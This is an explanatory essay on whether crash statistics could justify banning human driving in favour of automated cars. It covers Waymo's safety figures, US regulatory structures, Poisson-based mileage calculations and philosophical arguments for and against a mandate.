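# When could statistics justify removing human control from AI systems?

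## The decisions at stake and the data behind them

An automated driving system is hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, without needing a person to watch the road. Companies in several American cities use such systems to run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest service, Alphabet's Waymo, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that over those miles its cars were in 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, put the reduction at 68% for all crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

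Even if both figures are right, crash statistics alone are not enough to decide whether a government may forbid people to drive. How much they help depends on exactly what the government is deciding.

### Permission, dropped requirement, mandate

People use the phrase "removing the human driver" for three different legal acts. A government can permit a company to run cars without a human operator, which leaves everyone else free to drive. It can drop a requirement meant for human operators, such as the rule that a car must have a brake pedal. Or it can impose a mandate that takes control away from people who now have it.

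California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has granted permissions for driverless cars since 2018. Its latest rules, set out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to sell rides. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The light-vehicle minimum cannot prove much by itself, because at the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, a driver would have, on average, about 0.01 serious-injury crashes in 50,000 miles. The department therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

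Mistakenly permitting driverless cars largely harms people who never chose to ride in them: pedestrians, other drivers, and fire crews blocked by a stalled car. In October 2023 a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Refusing permission can also be a mistake. Around 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions each year, and if driverless cars are safer, permitting them sooner would prevent some of those deaths.

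A driverless permit is easy to withdraw. Twenty-two days after the Cruise crash, the California DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise never regained the right to operate without a driver. At the time, the department's only formal sanctions were suspension and revocation. Since April 2026 it can also reduce the size of a fleet, restrict its area or hours, or require a person in the driver's seat again.

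In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, proposed to end the rule that every car must have a hand- or foot-operated brake control, but only for vehicles that no human will ever drive. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that those vehicles must still stop within the same distances and that cars with manual controls keep all the existing rules. The requirement for mirrors may be dropped next. Riders and bystanders would lose a fallback under such a change, since a firefighter cannot climb into a car without pedals and drive it out of the way, though nobody would lose the right to drive. The agency could restore the old rule through another round of rulemaking, but the cars built in the meantime would still have no pedals, and California's option of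 ordering a driver back into the seat would be of little use for them.

A mandate would forbid people to drive, which neither California's permits nor NHTSA's proposals do. It would burden every current driver, including careful ones and those in places that no driverless service has reached. It would also be the hardest of the three to undo, because a permission is easy to withdraw only while people can still drive. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. On both occasions, people could still travel in human-driven cars. After some years under a mandate,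 there would probably be fewer such cars and fewer practised drivers, so a government that discovered a fault across a whole fleet would have to choose between tolerating it and stopping traffic.

### Levels of automation and human roles

Regulators describe these systems with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale sorts systems by how they divide the driving between machine and person, not by how well either one drives.

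At Level 0, the person does everything. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, one at a time. A Level 2 system can handle both together, but the driver must stay fully engaged. The public can buy Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Level 3 systems, which are rare, do all the driving in some circumstances while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over on request. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, where the system does all the driving within its limits and any people inside are passengers. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere, in all conditions, but none exists.

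The legal line is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, including prototypes and vehicles with a safety operator on board. A Level 4 prototype may therefore have a person watching the road, as a Level 2 car does, and its crash record then reflects the combined performance of the system and that person.

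Engineers design a Level 4 system for particular areas, road types, speeds, weather and hours, which they call its operational design domain. These limits also restrict what the system's record can support. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none with appreciable snowfall, and excludes freeways, so it is evidence about driving in those conditions. A permission can be limited to the same conditions, but a national ban on human driving would apply far beyond them.

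Several people may stand in some relation to the car, and California's regulators distinguish them with care in their draft text, the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026):

- The driver has physical control of the vehicle when the automation is off.
- The test driver, an in-car supervisor, sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately.
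- The remote assistant works elsewhere and can advise a car that meets a situation it cannot manage, give it a new goal, or command it to reach a stable stop, but does not drive it.
- The remote driver, also elsewhere, brakes, steers or accelerates the car in real time.

A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle beyond summoning it and entering a destination.

The people above all of these have authority over a whole fleet. The company can halt its cars, the DMV can suspend a permit, and NHTSA can pursue a defect and oversee a recall. Local emergency officials in California can now close an area to driverless cars by electronic message, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

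Driverless operation removes the driver, but people in other roles keep some control over the cars. These roles are poor substitutes for one another. A driver may prevent a crash that is a second away, while a regulator sees a pattern across many cars and acts days or months later, which can protect future pedestrians but not those already hit. Evidence that a car does not need a driver therefore does not show that its fleet can do without someone who has the power to stop it.

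### How a crash rate is built

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by a measure of exposure, usually miles driven. To call the rate high or low, an analyst needs a benchmark, which here is the rate for human drivers. An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on each of these.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 2 million miles in a town in one year, and four of its cars are in crashes that injure someone. Its rate is 2 cars in injury crashes per million miles. In the same year, the residents drive 100 million miles, and the police record 300 injury crashes involving 500 of the residents' cars.

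The fleet's figure counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human benchmark should count the 500 cars, which gives 5 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing the 300 crashes by the miles would give 3 and understate the fleet's advantage. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list only crashes. Waymo cites figures showing that the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

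Four crashes is also a small enough number for luck to matter, and a fleet with the same true risk could have had two or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method for rare events assumes that their counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. For four crashes in 2 million miles, it gives a range of about 0.5 to 5.1 crashes per million miles. The human rate of 5 is just inside that range, so the year's data do not quite rule out that the fleet is no safer than the residents. A fleet with exactly the human rate would be expected to have ten crashes over that distance, but it would have four or fewer in about 3% of such years. If the fleet drove ten times as far and had 40 crashes, its rate would still be 2 per million miles,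 but the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.7, well below the human rate.

The benchmark itself may be wrong. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If that holds in the invented town, the 500 recorded vehicles are 68% of the true number, which is about 735.

| Benchmark for the invented town | Human rate per million miles | Fleet's rate compared with it | Within the fleet's interval of 0.5 to 5.1? |
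|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes (wrong unit) | 3.0 | 33% lower | Yes |
| Crashed vehicles | 5.0 | 60% lower | Yes, narrowly |
| Crashed vehicles, with the unreported ones added | 7.4 | 73% lower | No |

The fleet's driving is the same in every row. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the fleet's count, but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

Location affects the comparison as much as reporting does. In the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers have about four times the rate of serious-injury crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, 0.39 against 0.10 per million miles. These benchmarks are averages over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo uses the average because it wants to know how its cars change current road safety, and because good data on the miles sober drivers cover are hard to find. The average is a reasonably good benchmark for deciding whether to permit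 driverless cars. But a mandate would also stop people who drive much better than average from driving, and a comparison with the average doesn't show whether their own journeys would become safer.

### Police reports and the Standing General Order

American figures for crashes involving human drivers come mostly from police reports, which states collect into databases. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then, for instance to avoid a higher insurance premium. The figures for miles driven come from separate official estimates of traffic.

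Figures for automated cars come from crash reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The manufacturers and operators that the agency lists must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some circumstances if it is less. Makers of Level 2 cars have to report only crashes covered by the five-day rule, and they may never learn of one unless the owner tells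 them. A company that fails to report risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The two sources differ because police record crashes that come to their notice, while NHTSA wants early warning of defects. NHTSA's definition of a crash therefore includes any physical impact that causes any damage, and even a collision between two other vehicles if the automated car allegedly contributed to it. Before the latest amendment took effect in June 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash, though few people would call the police about it. Comparing raw counts from the order with raw counts from police files therefore tends to make automated cars look worse than they are.

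The order also does not yield crash rates, because companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. The agency's own analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), counted 65 crashes of light vehicles in the second half of 2021 and 434 in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, the share with no safety driver on board rose from 5% to 89%. Driverless cars may have become more dangerous, or there may have been far more of them on the road, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, which is why nearly all the comparisons with human drivers are about Waymo. California's new rules will require every permit holder in the state to report total miles, and to keep reporting crashes in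 the federal format even if NHTSA stops requiring them.

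## Moral arguments for forbidding human driving, and the facts they need

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing for a ban on human driving years before any company had a crash record that could support one. They therefore argued that people should have to stop driving if driverless cars become safer than human drivers. Crash data are evidence only about whether that condition is met. But "safer" can mean several things, and justifying a ban on human driving depends on more of them than justifying permission for driverless cars does.

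### The drunk robot

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once they are less dangerous. By then, they write, a person at the wheel will be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. Their argument has five steps:

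1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. (Moral)
2. The public resents danger from drivers when it is not necessary for getting around, as its support for drink-driving laws shows. (Empirical, about attitudes)
3. Driverless cars can make the same journeys with less danger to other people. (Empirical)
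4. Anyone who takes the wheel therefore adds a danger to others that the journey does not require. (Follows from 3)
5. Adding that danger is wrong, and the law should forbid it. (Moral conclusion)

Sparrow and Howard think the courts may act before legislatures do. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for taking the wheel of a car that would have driven itself more safely, or sue the manufacturer for leaving the steering wheel in. They think the first laws are more likely to ban manual controls in new cars, or stop people from taking over a car that can drive itself, than to ban human driving outright, because owners keep their cars for about ten years.

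### Drunk driving and vaccination

Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach a similar conclusion from more explicit premises. They assume that autonomous vehicles are as easy to get as conventional cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and put others at less risk. All four conditions are empirical. Given them, the argument runs as follows:

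1. If two ways of achieving something are equally available, effective and costly, a person must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury. (Moral)
2. Driving puts others at significantly higher risk than riding in an autonomous vehicle. (Empirical)
3. Autonomous vehicles serve the purposes of car travel at least as well. (Empirical)
4. So, where autonomous vehicles are as easy to get, a driver is choosing a significantly riskier way of doing the same thing. (Follows from 2 and 3)
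5. So, once autonomous vehicles are available at a comparable cost, people must not drive. (Follows from 1 and 4)

The analogy with drunk driving supports the moral premise. Nearly everyone agrees that people must not drive drunk, even when finding another way home is inconvenient. Bhargava and Berkey infer that we already accept a stricter rule than their premise, one that requires the safer option even when it is modestly more burdensome. They would count a risk only 5 or 10% higher as significant if it affected a large population.

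Showing that people ought not to drive does not yet show that the state may stop them. For that, Bhargava and Berkey turn to vaccination:

1. The state may require vaccination, because people who refuse it endanger others and because everyone is better protected when more people are vaccinated. (Moral, and contested)
2. Autonomous vehicles also protect people more as more people use them, since the vehicles can coordinate with one another. (Empirical)
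3. The main objections to compulsory vaccination, that it intrudes on the body and exposes people to a new kind of risk, do not apply to cars. (Partly empirical)
4. So the state may ban the production, sale and purchase of new conventional cars for public roads. (Moral conclusion)

They would let people keep driving their existing cars during a transition, and would allow driving on private roads and racetracks.

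Even if one accepts every moral step, the argument does not yet apply to any car on the road, because Bhargava and Berkey restrict it to Level 5 vehicles, which do not exist. They also say that people have to give up driving only if riding in one is no more dangerous for them than driving themselves. That amounts to a fifth empirical condition, and it may not hold for careful drivers.

The comparison with vaccine risks is also doubtful. Cars that run the same software can fail in the same way at the same time, as many of Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut, while individual human errors do not spread like that. This counts against Bhargava and Berkey's claim that passengers would face only smaller amounts of the risks they already face as drivers.

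### The surgeon's case for rapid adoption

In December 2025 Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at a trauma centre, made a public-health case for driverless cars in the New York Times. He had studied Waymo's figures, which showed reductions of more than 90% in some of the worst kinds of crash. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) quotes Slotkin's central comparison, which is with a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. Slotkin concludes that expanding the use of autonomous vehicles quickly is a public health imperative.

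The comparison with a drug trial stopped early for benefit is a strong argument for permitting driverless cars, because a regulator who waits for perfect evidence accepts the current death toll in the meantime. But stopping a trial early lets patients on placebo take the drug without requiring anyone to, so the comparison does not by itself support forbidding human driving. A trial also assigns patients to groups at random, whereas Waymo chose where its cars would drive.

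Schneier contrasts Slotkin's essay with an argument that uses the same drug-trial analogy in the opposite way. One of the writers of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* argues that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries as the testing of autonomous vehicles. This argument is weaker because it leaves out the comparison group. A trial's monitors can conclude little from deaths among treated patients until they know how many untreated patients died.

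In May 2026 Slotkin, the physician Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians published *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths* on the doctors' network Doximity. They want Congress and NHTSA to make every operator report crash rates per mile, and states to remove unwarranted barriers. They do not ask for a mandate, and write, "We are not asking anyone to surrender their keys." One signatory, Daniel Kraft, went further in a 2026 interview with the health-care newsletter Hospitalogy. Kraft wants Congress to create a body that could halt unsafe trials of autonomous vehicles and stop the "human-driver placebo arm" once the safety benefit is overwhelming. Taken literally, the second power would let that body impose a mandate.

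Slotkin also disagrees with Bhargava and Berkey about when the benefits would arrive. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin suggests that early adoption may bring disproportionate gains, and gives a made-up example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates, relayed by the European Commission, that autonomous vehicles would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. With around 40,000 deaths a year, 10% adoption would prevent only about 3% of them. If Slotkin is right, voluntary adoption would secure much of the benefit and a mandate would add less. Under the estimates, much of the benefit would depend on the last reluctant drivers. But the estimates are projections, and nobody has observed a fleet that is 90% autonomous.

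### Liberty and the value of driving

People want to keep driving for different reasons, and a ban would affect them differently. *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), a Verdict column by the legal scholar Michael Dorf, lists some of these reasons. Some people enjoy driving, while others would be anxious in a car they did not control, just as some people are afraid to fly and travel by road even though it is more dangerous. The law often respects such preferences. For example, it permits skydiving, and it sets minimum safety standards for cars without requiring everyone to buy the safest model.

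Dorf nevertheless expects the case for a ban to succeed eventually. Unlike skydivers, who mostly risk their own lives, drivers also endanger other people, and regulators raise the standard of "safe enough" as technology improves. Bhargava and Berkey likewise consider the lost pleasure of driving a modest loss, since people could still drive on a track. Müller and Gogoll's *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020) also concludes that human drivers should leave regular traffic once autonomous cars are significantly safer, but proposes a way to accommodate people who love driving.

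People could still drive for pleasure on a track, but other things would be lost under a ban. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, describe driving as one of the most widely shared human activities, in which people of every kind must deal with one another on the same roads. They give this as a reason to introduce any ban gradually, not to reject one altogether. Drivers also value going where they like without cameras or a large company being involved. Better crash figures would not remove that objection, because it concerns who controls the car.

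None of this clearly amounts to a right to drive. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried and failed to derive one from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, but found more support for it in the consequences of letting people drive. If the right depends on those consequences, evidence about them could strengthen it or take it away.

### Other safety measures, and more travel

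A government that wants fewer road deaths has other options. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) lists devices that stop drivers from speeding, restrictions on oversized vehicles, traffic cameras, protected bike lanes and better public transport. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Zipper argues that many such measures are far cheaper and faster than replacing human drivers, and that politicians may put them off if they expect automation to solve the problem.

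This changes the comparison needed to justify a mandate, though it does not refute Sparrow and Howard's moral premise, and a city can build bike lanes and admit robotaxis at the same time. If conventional cars had speed limiters, human drivers would crash less, and a ban on driving would prevent fewer deaths than we would estimate from today's figures. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a limiter as a restriction but will welcome automation as an improvement. That may be true of people who find driving a chore, but a ban takes far more away from someone who wants to drive than a limiter does.

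Zipper's other objection is that comfortable, affordable robotaxis would lead people to travel more. If automation cuts crashes per mile by a fraction *r* and total driving grows by a fraction *g*, the number of crashes is multiplied by (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*). In Zipper's example, automation is 20% safer and driving grows by 30%, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

If automation cuts crashes per mile by a fraction *r*, total crashes stay level when driving grows by a fraction *g* = *r*/(1 − *r*). A 25% rise in driving would cancel a 20% safety gain, but driving would have to double to cancel a 50% gain, and more than triple to cancel the 68% reduction that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported for Waymo. The objection that extra driving would offset the safety gain is therefore serious if automation is only modestly safer, and much weaker if the largest published reductions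 hold up across a whole country.

Driverless cars drive some miles empty, which makes the test harder to pass. The engineer Phil Koopman told Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. A robotaxi that drives one empty mile for every occupied mile must crash half as often per mile as a private car to match its crash rate per mile of passenger travel. A 68% reduction per mile would become a 36% reduction per mile of passenger travel. If passengers switch from buses and trains, which are safer than cars, the gain would shrink further. Researchers could measure these effects while adoption is still voluntary, which is a reason to permit driverless cars well before deciding on a mandate.

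### Allowing without requiring

The journalist Kelsey Piper is enthusiastic about driverless cars but opposes making them mandatory. In The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, Piper points out that a government can allow a good thing without requiring it. Piper argues that good drivers should remain free to drive, while courts should be stricter with dangerous ones. Judges hesitate to take a licence from a repeat drunk driver who has no other way to get to work. If that person could ride in a driverless car, the judge could protect the public without taking away the person's livelihood.

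The same essay reports a poll in which 28% of Americans wanted their town to allow self-driving cars and 41% wanted to ban them. Piper thinks some people resist because they fear that allowing the cars will lead to requiring them. If so, campaigning for a mandate now could delay the permissions that would save lives sooner.

The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* also argues for focusing on high-risk drivers because a duty requires stronger evidence than a permission. It cites a City, University of London survey in which only 18% of respondents were comfortable with autonomous cars that were merely as safe as the average driver.

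### When the average falls and the safest drivers lose

Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths. A driverless car may therefore be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers.

Suppose everyone in an invented country drives the same distance. The table gives the number of serious injuries each group's driving causes per 100 million miles. The last row gives the figures for a self-driving car, whoever is inside.

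| Who or what drives | Share of drivers | Injuries to the person in the car | Injuries to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 60% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary drivers | 30% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Dangerous drivers | 10% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Average human driver | | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Automated car | | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Automation halves the average number of injuries, from 8 to 4. But a careful driver who switches to an automated car raises the number from 2 to 4, and half of the additional injuries are to other people. Sparrow and Howard's argument likens human drivers to drunk drivers because they are more dangerous than automated cars. It gives no reason to stop this careful driver from driving, because here the automated car is the more dangerous of the two.

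Careful drivers could still gain from a universal ban, since most of the danger they face comes from other people's driving. If the injuries to others fall evenly on everyone, a careful driver faces 5 injuries per 100 million miles, 1 from their own driving and 4 from everyone else's. A universal ban would reduce this to 4. Banning only the dangerous drivers would reduce it to 2.7 and cut the country's total to 3.4, below the 4 that the universal ban achieves.

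The result depends on the invented numbers. If automation cut the average by 90%, to 0.8, the automated car would be safer than even the careful drivers, and a universal ban would prevent more injuries than a partial one. A partial ban also requires the state to identify dangerous drivers before they hurt someone, and past convictions identify them only roughly. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes is far larger than the 50% assumed here, but it is still a comparison with the average driver.

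Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to become safer than the best human drivers soon after they become safer than the average one. Until then, they say, governments should reason as utilitarians, because delaying driverless cars would risk many lives to protect a few. This is a good reason to allow driverless cars on the road, but not to ban careful drivers in the invented country, where letting them drive prevents more injuries.

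How injuries are divided between occupants and others also matters. Suppose the automated car caused 2.5 injuries to its occupants and 0.5 to others. Careful drivers who switched would make other people safer but put themselves in more danger, and a mandate would force them to accept that risk. Bhargava and Berkey's argument does not cover this case. If automation protected only the person inside, a ban on human driving would be purely paternalistic, and Dorf's comparison with skydiving would fully apply.

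The "others" also include different groups. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) relays the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that society might reject a lower death toll if more cyclists died. Waymo reports large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, and those figures matter more for a mandate than the reduction for its own passengers.

The engineer Henry Liu told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. A government could limit a ban on human driving to streets of that kind where driverless cars have a long record, such as those in a city centre, rather than apply it to the whole country.

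To justify a mandate on safety grounds, a government would have to establish that:

1. The automated cars endanger other people less than the drivers whom the ban would stop, including the careful ones.
2. Riding in one is no more dangerous for those drivers than driving themselves.
3. No group outside the car, such as cyclists, would be in more danger than before.
4. The evidence covers the roads, speeds and weather in which the ban would apply, and the software that people would have to use.
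5. Everyone who loses the right to drive can make the same journeys in an automated car at about the same cost.
6. Total deaths and injuries would fall even after counting extra trips, empty miles and passengers drawn from public transport.
7. Compulsion would prevent substantially more harm than voluntary adoption combined with narrower measures, such as speed limiters and bans on dangerous drivers.

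## How many miles are needed to show that a system is safer

Before mandating automated cars on safety grounds, a government would have to know that they are safer than the human drivers it would ban. Crashes that kill or badly injure someone are rare, so a fleet can drive a great many miles without one and still be no safer than those drivers. The number of miles needed depends on how rare such crashes are, how much safer the cars really are, and how large a chance of error the government will accept.

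### The Poisson model and the rule of three

The Poisson model assumes that a fleet has the same small chance of a crash on every mile, and that one crash makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ crashes per mile and the fleet drives n miles, it will have λn crashes on average. The probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λn). A fleet that is expected to have one crash therefore has none 37% of the time, and a fleet that is expected to have three has none 5% of the time.

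The rule of three reverses this calculation to find the highest crash rate that is still believable after a fleet has driven n miles without a crash. Setting the probability of no crashes, e^(−λn), equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, or λ ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one crash, so 3/n is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate. After ten million miles without a crash, for example, the limit is 0.3 crashes per million miles.

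A fleet must drive about three times the average distance between human crashes, without crashing, to show that its crash rate is lower than the human rate. The multiple rises to 4.7 if the fleet has one crash, 6.3 if it has two and 7.8 if it has three.

Real fleets violate both assumptions to some extent. The crash rate changes with the roads and the software, and a fault that many cars share can cause several crashes at once. These linked crashes make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

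### From half a millennium to a few years

The classic statement of the problem is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by RAND, an American policy research institute. The paper calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars (the project that became Waymo) had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The table gives the paper's main results, all at 95% confidence.

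| What the driving should show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

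The first row uses the rule of three. The second uses the fact that the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so researchers must observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%.

The last row also accounts for the chance that a fleet that really is 20% safer has a few more deaths than expected and fails the test. After 5 billion miles, that chance is still 50%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also require 80% power, meaning that such a fleet would pass four times out of five, and this raises the distance to 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

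They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as the evidence came in.

Two things have changed since then. First, the fleet is larger. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers in under six weeks what the hypothetical hundred cars would cover in a year. Its 271.3 million driverless miles exceed every distance in the injury and crash columns. But at 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

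The other change is that the reported advantage is much larger than 20%. If the fleet's true rate is lower than the human rate λ_H by a fraction A, the formula behind the table's last row becomes

n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × λ_H)

where 6.2 comes from the chosen confidence and power. Because A is squared, a 50% reduction in deaths takes a tenth as many miles to detect as a 20% reduction, about 1.1 billion. A 5% reduction takes 215 billion. For deaths, Waymo would need about a thousand years at its present pace to detect a difference of 5%, which Bhargava and Berkey would still count as significant.

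Kalra and Paddock call even these distances optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. The rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A mandate would last for decades, so the right comparison is with the people who would otherwise be driving the cars of the 2030s and 2040s.

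### Fatal crashes

For deaths, the best human benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. That is 0.022 vehicles per million miles, about twice the rate that RAND used, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash rather than every death.

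Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the same places and years and had no fatal crash. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the local human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and the probability that it would have had none is e^(−1.1), or about one third. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower.

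Waymo does not compare deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful test, so the count has to come from other sources. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one death in the reports up to 26 August 2025, from a collision in San Francisco that January. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 injury or airbag crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, describes another. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it entered a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. That makes two fatal crashes, though a count based on published accounts may miss one.

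By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, 59% fewer than the 4.9 that the human rate predicts over that distance. But the exact Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from 95% below the human rate to 49% above it. A fleet with exactly the human rate would be involved in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 14% of the time.

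The next table shows how each fatal crash postpones the answer, at the human rate of 0.022 per million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | One-sided 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 352 million |

The last row may already apply. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026. If that is the third death and there have been no more, Waymo would pass the required 352 million miles in about November 2026, at 4 million a week. A first answer to the question that RAND thought would take centuries could come within months, at least for comparisons with average drivers on city streets.

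All of these counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind, and in Dallas a human-driven car hit the man first. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so excluding such cases only from Waymo's count would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour.

More miles are needed when a system is compared with better drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites Phil Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers cover perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. To show a lower death rate than theirs, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death, or more than 1.5 billion miles with three deaths. A mandate would also stop unimpaired drivers from driving, so these longer distances matter more when considering one.

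### Serious injuries

Crashes with a serious injury or a death are roughly ten times as common as fatal crashes alone, and for this wider category the existing mileage is ample. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than the benchmark predicts over 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 94.82%. Those two figures imply about 3 crashes against 58 expected. (Waymo took the injuries from police reports, where it could get them.)

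The exact 95% interval for a count of three crashes is 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing these numbers by 58, the average expected at the human rate, gives a ratio of 0.05 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.15, which is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. A fleet with the human rate would essentially never have as few as three such crashes.

This calculation treats the 58 as exact, although it is also an estimate. That makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet's count. Waymo shows, using its own count of 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, that enlarging the human sample beyond 100 million miles barely changes the interval.

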